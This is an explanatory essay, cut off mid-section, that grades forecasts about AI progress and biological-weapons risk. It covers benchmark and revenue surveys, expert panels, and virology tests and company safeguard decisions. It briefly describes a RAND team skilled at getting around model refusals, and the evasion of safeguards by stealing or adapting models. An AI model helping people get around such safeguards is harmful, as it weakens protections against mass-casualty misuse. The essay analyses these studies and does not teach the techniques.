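AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, surveyed 421 people from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025 about where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The respondents came mainly from its newsletter and social media posts (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025).

These forecasters were not a cross-section of AI experts. Epoch AI reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. If worry about AI makes people overestimate its progress, this group should have overestimated it.

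Five questions were about the best AI score on a benchmark (a standard test). RE-Bench has open-ended machine-learning problems, on which a strong human solution scores 1. SWE-bench Verified uses real software bugs, Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking contests, OSWorld covers everyday computer work, and FrontierMath has extremely hard math problems.

| Question | Level given to respondents | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
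|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the top national problem | Under 0.5% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall, but the near-perfect one for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%, up from the previous best of 2%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about ten points too high after it, and the combined median fell between the two.

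The largest error in the benchmark forecasts was on Cybench, which tests hacking ability and was the benchmark most closely related to a danger. Some respondents thought companies would avoid reporting high scores because these would reveal that their models could hack. The organizers had also unknowingly given respondents an outdated starting score, since a US government institute had already measured 45%. If the median respondent had predicted the same 27-point gain from 45%, the forecast would have been 72%, still ten points below the actual score.

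The revenue forecasts were the least accurate. "Annualized" means one month's revenue times 12. The $4.7 billion starting figure relied on numbers for OpenAI from August 2024, and the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold. Some respondents gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Only 58% of the revenue ranges contained it, compared with 70% to 87% for the five benchmarks.

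The respondents overestimated public concern about AI, expecting it to be about three times as high as it was. Some had predicted that job losses and safety fears would make AI a leading political issue. The respondents, who were themselves worried about AI, forecast its test scores fairly well but underestimated how much customers would pay for it.

The results don't show who is right about the longer run. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the benchmark results would "naively" suggest human-level machines around 2030, the respondents' median date. But people who expected such machines after 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as those who expected them sooner. Someone can correctly predict rising test scores and still believe that the tests are weak evidence of whether AI can replace workers.

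### Forecasts of OpenAI's danger ratings

Four other questions in the survey were more closely related to warnings of danger. Under its 2023 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated its models' risk in four areas as low, medium, high or critical. Respondents estimated the chance that each area's pre-safeguard rating would rise by the end of 2025.

| Risk area | Rise in question | Median forecast | Resolution | Brier score |
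|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy (acting without human control) | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None: OpenAI dropped the category | None |

The three scores average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, because of the weapons question. According to Epoch AI, many respondents argued that models would struggle to help experts invent a new kind of threat, and they were apparently right. But a model could also reach "high" by enabling someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, to create such a weapon. Respondents didn't expect that, and Epoch AI judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had met the standard.

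However, that question's resolution is debatable. OpenAI replaced the framework in April 2025 and redefined the biological and chemical category. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected the weapons question to end as ambiguous, but the final results count it as a yes. Without it, the respondents' average score is 0.14, which is good. Metaculus posted the same question as *OpenAI flags high AI CBRN risk by 2025*. Forecasters there gave only a 10% chance, and Metaculus had not resolved the question by July 2026. Few people forecast Metaculus' copies of the survey questions, and only eight forecast the one on cybersecurity.

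OpenAI also made a forecast about the weapons rating. In the safety report for Deep Research, a research tool it released in early 2025, it wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross the threshold "in the near future". It gave no exact deadline, but if we accept the survey's resolution, OpenAI was right within the year and the median respondent was wrong. OpenAI had the advantage of seeing its unreleased models and deciding its own ratings. Anyone forecasting these ratings has to predict both what a model can do and how cautiously the company will describe it.

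### Ajeya Cotra's self-scoring

Ajeya Cotra is one of the few forecasters who publish their predictions and then grade them in detail. She works at METR, which measures AI systems' abilities, and came third in the AI Digest survey.

On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that her 2025 forecasts were too high on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she had forecast about a week before the o3 announcement. She predicted that the three companies' revenue would reach about $17 billion, just over half the true figure. She first blamed this error on misreading "annualized", but then realized the cause was probably that she had multiplied the survey's outdated starting figure by a growth rate.

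In January 2026 Cotra published forecasts for the end of that year. One was about METR's "time horizon". A model with a 50% time horizon of five hours succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a human expert five hours. The best model then had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, and Cotra's median forecast for December was 24 hours.

Cotra had abandoned that forecast by early March. She explains in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only two and a half months after the previous record holder. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% range from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. She now guessed that the true time horizon would pass 100 hours by December, although METR might not be able to measure it.

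She had also named ten tasks that AI might manage by the end of 2026. She gave five of them about an 80% chance and the other five about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her verdicts as of August 13, which she reached with help from two AI models.

| Field | Task given about 80% | Status | Task given about 20% | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
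| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | On track | Make a short film fit for a festival | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | Not done |
| Math | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Done "in spirit" |

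Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities may still turn out to be well calibrated. If AI completes four of the first five tasks and one of the second five by December 31, the number completed will match her forecasts exactly, even though she was wrong about when in the year it would happen.

AI was furthest ahead of Cotra's forecasts in math, where a computer can check the answer, and furthest from success at organizing a wedding, which requires months of dealing with caterers and guests. She attributed the difficulty with weddings to AI agents' poor reliability and judgment. Many harms also require reliable work in the outside world, so fast progress in math doesn't mean that all dangers are approaching equally fast.

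Cotra is often counted among those most worried about AI, but she gave only a 0.5% chance that humans would permanently lose control of some AI systems in 2026. She gave a 10% chance that AI would take over nearly all AI research at a leading company. If neither happens, both she and anyone who called the ideas absurd will have excellent scores on these forecasts.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

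The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, started a larger project in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who answer new questions every month, alongside about 60 superforecasters and 1,000 members of the public. The institute invited widely cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers. It plans to run the panel for at least three years and bases part of participants' pay on accuracy. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys, and superforecasters spent a median of 90. Arvind Narayanan, one of the skeptics in the dispute over election deepfakes, is a co-author.

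The experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, though the superforecasters expected slightly slower progress. Both groups expected much less progress than the heads of leading AI companies, who were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, the panel's closest match to those predictions, and a 28% chance to a "slow" scenario, in which AI hardly improves on its 2025 level.

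These percentages are hard to interpret because panelists were predicting how their colleagues would judge the situation in 2030. Someone certain that progress would be moderate could still expect 23% of the others to call it rapid. A reader raised this problem in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), and the institute changed the wording of its report.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the panel, compared its forecasts with events in October 2026 and found that AI progress had already exceeded many of them (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

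| Question | Forecast | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, end of 2026 | Most well below 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work done with AI's help, end of 2025 | About 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

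The FrontierMath result is the most striking, because fewer than a quarter of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more even for 2030. Todd expected faster progress than most of the panel but predicted only 32% for the end of 2026. He attributes the error partly to being unsure, in early 2025, whether a recent acceleration would last. He had often made forecasts midway between the old trend and the new one, but progress continued at the new, faster rate.

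But scoring the panel this early favors the conclusion that everyone underestimated the speed of progress. A forecast that AI will score 75% by 2030 can be proved too low in 2026, but not too high until 2030. Of the four questions in the table, only the one about work had reached its deadline. The panel also made forecasts about robot taxis and AI-designed drugs, and if those were too optimistic, the evidence will come later. Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on economic growth or employment by this point.

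### The Millennium Prize question

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for solving seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve another, or substantially help solve it, by 2027, about 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. In a separate survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, which Todd cites, the median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054.

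AI needed less than two years. According to Todd, in September 2026 OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe flowing fluids.

The panel's question is still open, though, because it depends on the Clay Institute's rules. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains that the Clay Institute accepts a solution only after it has been published in a suitable outlet, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it, so the Navier–Stokes solution can't qualify before late 2028. Mayland had noticed this delay and gave a 2% chance for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

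| Deadline | Expected resolution | Experts | Mayland | Brier, experts | Brier, Mayland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | No | 10% | 2% | 0.01 | 0.0004 |
| 2030 | Yes, if the Clay Institute acts promptly | 20% | 40% | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 2040 | Yes | 60% | 80% | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The 2030 result could depend on how long the Clay Institute takes to recognize the solution, which is unrelated to AI. The institute took seven years to recognize the one earlier solution, and a similar delay would push recognition of this one past 2030. The experts would then get a better score on that question than Mayland (0.04 against 0.16), even though Mayland was closer to the truth about AI.

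The panelists' reasons are a better guide to who understood the technology. Many of those with low forecasts thought that these problems needed deep new concepts, and one specialist wrote that current AI could not do such creative work "at all". Those with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Mayland said that his own forecast depended most on how seriously to take Hassabis. In June 2025 the Clay Institute's president had said that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. Hassabis's remark turned out to be about Navier–Stokes, which a rival company solved about two months after that year and a half ended.

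### How the panel changed its mind in 2026

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated one of its first questions, which asked panelists to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale. An 8 meant a "technology of the century" such as electricity, and a 9 meant a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, but barely changed among the public.

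The survey also asked when most panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition required an AI system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happens, a median date of 2050. Because that date assumes it happens, the overall chance by 2050 is roughly half of 80%, or 40%.

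The superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts'. In the 2022 tournament they had expected it in 2060, 14 years later than the experts. The definitions and participants differ, so the dates are not strictly comparable, but superforecasters no longer seem to expect advanced AI later than experts do. They also expected AI to succeed 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

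Even the revised forecasts soon looked too slow. When the survey opened on April 20, the longest task on which a model succeeded 80% of the time took a human expert 1.5 hours. Experts expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

### Dated forecasts by developers and skeptics

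The bold public claims about AI progress come from company leaders and their critics, and few include both a deadline and a clear threshold. The critics in this section doubted that AI would progress quickly, which is different from doubting that it is dangerous.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | AI smarter than any human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI writes 90% of code | 2025 | Missed, if it meant all code |
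| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Solution to a Millennium Prize problem | About July 2026 | Missed by two months, and by a rival |
| Anthropic | "Powerful AI" | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Open |
| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist | No artificial general intelligence in 2025 | End of 2025 | Correct |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | AI won't clearly beat trained people at forecasting world events | Others set November 2026 | Close, probably correct |

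The verdicts on Musk and Amodei come from AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that had graded five forecasts by September 2026 and counted only one as correct. The rate is low partly because the site tracks "the loudest public predictions". It also marks Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would "join the workforce" in 2025 as missed, although that forecast is too vague to grade. The verdict on Amodei depends on whose code is counted, because 90% of the code at an AI company is much easier to reach than 90% of all code.

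Anthropic's forecast is the most important one not yet resolved. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the company's March 2025 advice to the US government, in which Anthropic said it expected AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. AI's 2026 results in mathematics fit that description, but the forecast also covers biology and engineering. Anthropic's date is more than 20 years earlier than the panel's median date for artificial general intelligence. However, the panel's definition sets conditions on cost and on every office occupation that an AI could fail to meet and still match a Nobel-winning scientist.

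Todd advises reading a company leader's "six months" as six to 18 months. By that standard, the leaders were months too early, while the AI researchers who answered "2054" were decades too late. The rule works for Hassabis but is little help with Musk's claim, which had no agreed test. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely rapid progress. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and Todd cites a later estimate of 70% to 90%. Revenue grew faster than in the scenario, where the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year by September 2026. Anthropic was at around $65 billion by then.

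People outside the companies also made forecasts that were too bold. *2025 in AI predictions*, a list of forecasts with verdicts, includes a forecast that an AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general knowledge test, by the end of 2025. The best score was about 37%. Another person predicted an AI incident in 2025 with billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths, but the list reports no strong sign of one.

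Marcus was right that 2025 would not bring artificial general intelligence, but this was an easy forecast because most of the panel would have said the same. He did worse on mathematics. Todd reports that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to foresee the coming advances in July 2025, and that Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

Kapoor and Narayanan's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI will transform society gradually, over decades, as electricity did. Most of its predictions can't be graded yet. The one about AI's forecasting ability is an exception because others turned it into a bet. In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja gave a 60% chance that AI would meaningfully outperform most trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events by the end of November 2026.

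Professional forecasters and the best AI systems came close to a tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) is more favorable to AI, saying that it now equals or beats the best humans on standard questions. Because a tie is not a meaningful lead, Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction was probably still correct at the deadline. Khoja's forecast would then have a Brier score of 0.36, compared with 0.16 if a judge preferred Alexander's evidence.

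Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes the panel's results from February 2026, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a forecasting test, by 2028. Superforecasters expected this sooner than any other group did. By November, Alexander was already listing ForecastBench among the tests on which AI had caught up.

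## When AI would match expert virologists

Of the developers' warnings about catastrophic misuse, one about biological weapons came closest to including a date. On July 25, 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate subcommittee that AI might soon help many more people carry out biological attacks.

### Amodei's conditions

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), Amodei said that some steps in causing harm with biology require specialist knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic and biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether AI could supply it, and found that the models of the time could fill in some of the steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw a "substantial risk" that AI would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces" within two to three years if progress continued at the same pace and "if appropriate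 guardrails and mitigations are not put in place".

The window for this forecast therefore ran from July 2025 to July 2026. It is a capability forecast, and "substantial risk" is too vague for a Brier score. A fair test needs a model with its safeguards switched off, because safeguards can stop a model from answering dangerous questions without removing the underlying knowledge. Amodei also warned that bad actors could avoid safeguards by stealing a model, building one or adapting one that anyone can download.

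Speakers at the hearing dropped some of these qualifications. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, records that Amodei repeated the forecast in his spoken statement but left out the condition about guardrails. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, had already told the witnesses that a number of them "put the timeline at two years" for some of the most severe biological dangers, which made a risk within two to three years sound more like a scheduled event.

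### The skeptics' replies

Some critics objected that outsiders couldn't check the evidence. Anthropic had briefed officials privately but published few details. In *Propaganda or Science*, a blogger known as 1a3orn examined the sources behind a policy paper that argued for banning powerful open models. The blogger concluded that Anthropic's statements were the paper's best evidence, and that they relied on data nobody outside the company could see.

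Hyperdimensional's *AI Biorisk*, a newsletter essay from early 2024, made the same complaint about Amodei's testimony. It also argued that a model trained on internet text should not be expected to produce new scientific insights. According to the essay, anyone with the equipment and expertise to make a new biological weapon probably wouldn't need AI, and anyone without them couldn't do much with its advice. The essay favored controls on physical supplies, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

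Biosecurity specialists disagreed with one another. For *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*, Matsakis (2023) interviewed Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who had talked to former scientists from the American and Soviet weapons programs. She said that each stage of such a program requires different, highly trained people, and that AI can't replace what they learn by working in a lab. Rocco Casagrande was more worried. His firm, Gryphon Scientific, had spent more than 150 hours testing Claude for Anthropic, and he found such models "a lot more capable than I thought they would be" in science. He had closer access to the models than most critics, but Anthropic was his client.

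None of these people gave a probability. The skeptics mostly argued that expert knowledge would not be enough for an attack, and said little about when AI would have it. They could therefore be right even if Amodei was right about the pace of progress.

### The RAND and OpenAI studies of 2024

In January 2024 two experiments compared people who had AI and the internet with people who had only the internet. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes RAND's experiment, in which teams played attackers and wrote plans. Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans for feasibility. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (OpenAI, 2024) describes OpenAI's experiment, in which people worked alone on research questions and specialists graded the answers without knowing who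 had used AI.

| | RAND | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 12 main teams of three | 50 biology experts and 50 students |
| Time | Up to 80 hours each over seven weeks | One session of up to five hours |
| AI | Two unnamed models from summer 2023, with safeguards | GPT-4; the experts' version did not refuse |
| Average effect of AI | 0.22 points lower on a 9-point scale | 0.88 points higher for experts and 0.25 for students on a 10-point scale |
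| Statistically significant | No | No |

The RAND teams with AI averaged 3.30 and those without it averaged 3.52. None of the plans was good enough to carry out. With only 12 teams, the margin of error in the difference was about one point either way. The true effect of AI could have been from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8, so the experiment could rule out a very large benefit but not a modest one.

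Safeguards also affected the result, because one of the two models refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web. Mouton and colleagues therefore added a team skilled at getting around refusals, and it earned the highest score, 5.24. They credited this to the team's careful reading of scientific papers, not to the model. The people on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot. Two other added teams, whose members knew little about biology or AI, came last and third from last despite having one.

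OpenAI's experiment was closer to the condition in Amodei's forecast, because the experts used a version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions. Their scores rose more than the students' did. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", and acknowledged that an experiment with 100 participants could detect only very large effects.

Critics disputed the statistics. Walsh (2024) explains that the results would have been significant if OpenAI had not applied a correction that raised the bar for significance. Researchers use such corrections because a study that makes many comparisons will probably find something by luck. If ten independent comparisons each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. But a stricter standard also misses more real effects. That tradeoff is reasonable in most research, but less so in a safety test,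 where missing a real danger may be worse than a false alarm.

Walsh also thought both organizations' headline conclusions might be overstated. RAND tested planning and OpenAI tested finding information, but neither tested whether anyone could make a weapon. RAND's announcement nevertheless said that language models "do not increase the risk" of such an attack by a non-state group.

The results were compatible with Amodei's forecast. He had said that the models of 2023 were unreliable, and the period he forecast began 18 months after the studies came out. Mouton also told reporters at the time that future models might be able to do what current ones could not, according to DailyAI.

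Still, the studies changed the debate. In April 2024, *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* (2024), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argued that the retreat from earlier alarm showed the danger of regulating too soon. That December, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that popular concerns "are not supported by the available scientific evidence". It recommended studying the whole chain of steps an attacker would need, including materials, skills and facilities, instead of only the information a model can supply. The conclusion fairly summarized the published experiments, but those experiments had tested models that were at least a year old.

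### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures whether a person or a model can work out what went wrong in a virology experiment. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions. In congressional testimony, Pannu (2025) says the test covers fundamental, visual and "tacit" knowledge, the last being know-how that people usually pick up through practice. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which used the test on a new model, notes that the test excludes explicitly hazardous material and that 172 of its 279 questions require images.

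In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8% of the questions correctly. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialties, even though they could search the web. o3 outscored 94% of the virologists.

This weakens the argument that a chatbot offers nothing beyond a search engine. The experts had a search engine and years of training, and most still scored lower than o3. But o3 got more than half the questions wrong, so someone who relied on it and couldn't recognize its mistakes would often have been misled.

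### The survey of experts and superforecasters

Just before these results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when AI would reach this level and how dangerous that would be. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports their answers, which they gave between December 2024 and February 2025. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

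Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, deliberately or by accident. They estimated it again assuming that AI had reached various levels of ability by early 2026.

| Assumption | Median expert's yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
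| The same, with stronger AI safeguards and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

A yearly risk of 0.3% means one such epidemic every 333 years on average, and 1.5% means one every 67 years. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the superforecasters gave similar answers.

The experts' fivefold increase, to 1.5%, reflects both the harm they expect from a model with a high VCT score and the risk from other dangerous abilities. If AI matched the best virologists by early 2026, that would mean it was improving faster than expected and would probably have some of those other abilities by 2028.

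The first two rows also imply something about timing. Write c for the chance that AI reaches the VCT threshold by early 2026, and r for the yearly risk if it does not. A consistent forecaster's overall estimate has to be the weighted average of the two cases:

0.3% = c × 1.5% + (1 − c) × r

Since r can't be negative, c can't be more than 20%. The medians come from different people, so the equation holds only roughly, but it suggests the experts thought AI was unlikely to reach the threshold so soon.

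The median expert oddly gave the third row a slightly lower risk than a high score on a written test, though it would seem much more dangerous if half of all non-experts could make a virus. Influenza is only one virus, and the gap may be noise. The experts may also have struggled to tell such small probabilities apart, as people did in the institute's earlier work on extinction. The general pattern, in which new abilities raise the risk and precautions lower it, is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

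If no such epidemic happens in 2028, that will be only weak evidence about which figure was right, favoring 0.3% over 1.5% by a ratio of just 1.01 to 1. It would take about 190 years without one to favor the lower figure by 10 to 1. Most forecasters have already slightly lowered their 2028 estimates after seeing the results of a practical laboratory trial, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

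### Who was wrong about the timing

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full study, reports that the median participant expected AI to match the best of five teams of virologists after 2030. The institute worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, to compare models with these teams. By April 2025, o3 had matched the best one.

The typical forecast was therefore more than five years too late, as o3 crossed the threshold about two months after the survey closed. OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, while the survey was under way, so an early version already existed when many participants predicted a wait of at least five years.

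In the 2022 tournament, AI experts underestimated progress less than superforecasters did. Here, experts and superforecasters made much the same mistake, perhaps because these experts knew virology and biosecurity rather than AI. Their doubts were common in the field. The virologists interviewed for *Virologist Opinions* were skeptical about how well AI performed in their own research, and even more doubtful that general-purpose models could help novices write detailed experimental plans.

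*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) takes the survey as a sign that experts "consistently underestimate" AI progress in their own fields. One test in one field is not enough to establish this, although the FrontierMath and Millennium Prize forecasts also support it.

The developers' forecasts look better on timing, but they concerned a different threshold:

| Forecaster | Event | Expected | What happened |
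|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, July 2023 | AI can fill in every missing step, if safeguards are lacking | July 2025 to July 2026 | Anthropic could not rule out serious help to novices from May 2025; "every step" is unproven |
| OpenAI, early 2025 | Models meaningfully help novices create known threats | "Near future" | OpenAI took precautions from July 2025 without definitive evidence |
| Experts and superforecasters, winter 2024–25 | AI matches the best team on the VCT | After 2030 | April 2025 |

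No developer publicly predicted a date for the VCT threshold, so nobody can say exactly how much better the companies would have done. The companies had also seen their own unreleased models. Amodei's forecast is the most impressive of the developers' because he made it two years ahead, when the existing models were still weak. He extended the trends in computing power and algorithms, a method that has worked well for forecasting other AI tests. Outsiders measured the result in the last row, while the companies judged their own results in the first two rows.

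### The safeguard decisions of 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which make a model harder to steal and harder to use for building weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had prepared them early because it expected its upcoming models to be more likely to need them.

Anthropic applied the protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that Opus 4 would give meaningful help to people with a basic scientific education, according to its later account. It did not say that the model had crossed the danger threshold. *Activating ASL-3 Protections* said that the company's policy allowed it to apply "a higher standard than we are sure is needed", and that it might remove the protections if further study showed they were unnecessary.

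OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" risk in biology and chemistry as a precaution. It said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had previously warned that such models could help "people with minimal expertise" (quoted in *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization*, 2026).

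This reasoning makes sense for deciding on safeguards, since even a small chance of disaster can justify a precaution. But it is much weaker as evidence that a forecast has come true. "We can't rule it out" is compatible with a 10% chance or a 90% chance, and a company can fail to rule something out simply because its tests are poor.

Anthropic based its decision partly on a planning trial in which people with Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet. Anthropic had set a fivefold gain as the sign of significant risk, but still considered the result uncomfortably close. The group without Claude scored 25%, so if the scale ended at 100%, a fivefold gain was impossible. In that case, the trial might have missed a real danger, which supports Anthropic's caution but not its choice of threshold.

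Others thought the companies were not cautious enough. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, written on the day the ASL-3 news broke, accuses the company of weakening its 2023 promises. It also quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, who went further than the official wording when he said of someone trying to make a virus like the one behind COVID-19, "our modeling suggests that this might be possible." *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments overestimated tacit knowledge as a barrier and used inadequate tests, which could create a false sense of security.

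These decisions also bear on Amodei's condition, because the leading companies put guardrails in place before or soon after his window opened, though the guardrails were imperfect. In April 2026 Meta claimed that its Muse Spark model refused 98% of requests about biological weapons, according to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization*. If each request had an independent 2% chance of getting through, at least one of 50 would succeed about 64% of the time. Real requests are not independent, and one answer is far from a workable plan, but a high refusal rate alone doesn't show that a determined person would fail.

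### What a virology score says about the 2023 warning

An AI that could fill in every missing step would almost certainly do well on the VCT, so Amodei's forecast would have looked wrong if models had still been scoring far below virologists in July 2026. Models outscored the virologists before his forecast window opened, which counts in his favor.

How much the result supports Amodei depends on how likely a high score would be if he were wrong. Suppose a model that could supply all the missing knowledge would certainly beat the experts, and one that couldn't would still beat them half the time. The result would then double the odds that Amodei was right. Someone who had given him a 20% chance of being right would raise it to 33%, and would still think he was probably wrong.

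The score is stronger evidence against two specific skeptical claims: that language models only repeat what a web search would find, and that AI would need until the 2030s to match the best virologists on such questions. It isn't evidence against Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument, because a written test doesn't require handling anything fragile. The *Beam Model Technical Report* likewise treats the VCT as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out a biological attack from beginning to end.

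Amodei had forecast a capability, so the absence of a known AI-assisted mass attack by July 2026 does not refute his warning either. Mass biological attacks were extremely rare before AI. Mouton and colleagues cite a database in which only 36 of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years used a biological weapon, and the median death toll of those 36 was zero. Even if many more people became able to carry out a mass attack, years might pass without one if very few of them wanted to. Amodei has not withdrawn the warning, and SFist's *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that he still considered biological weapons the greatest concern in 2026.

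His forecast was about people, but the VCT tests a model working alone on questions virologists have already written. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it accurately, and recognize when the model's answer is wrong.

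## Whether AI would help novices in the laboratory

Skeptics doubt that AI would help amateurs make biological weapons mainly because they think the work requires tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and can't easily put into words. A beginner can read in a written procedure that they should keep a sample sterile or check that cells look healthy, but may still lack the skill to do either. If amateurs fail for lack of such skill, a model's ability to outscore virologists on a written test matters little.

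### How high the barrier is

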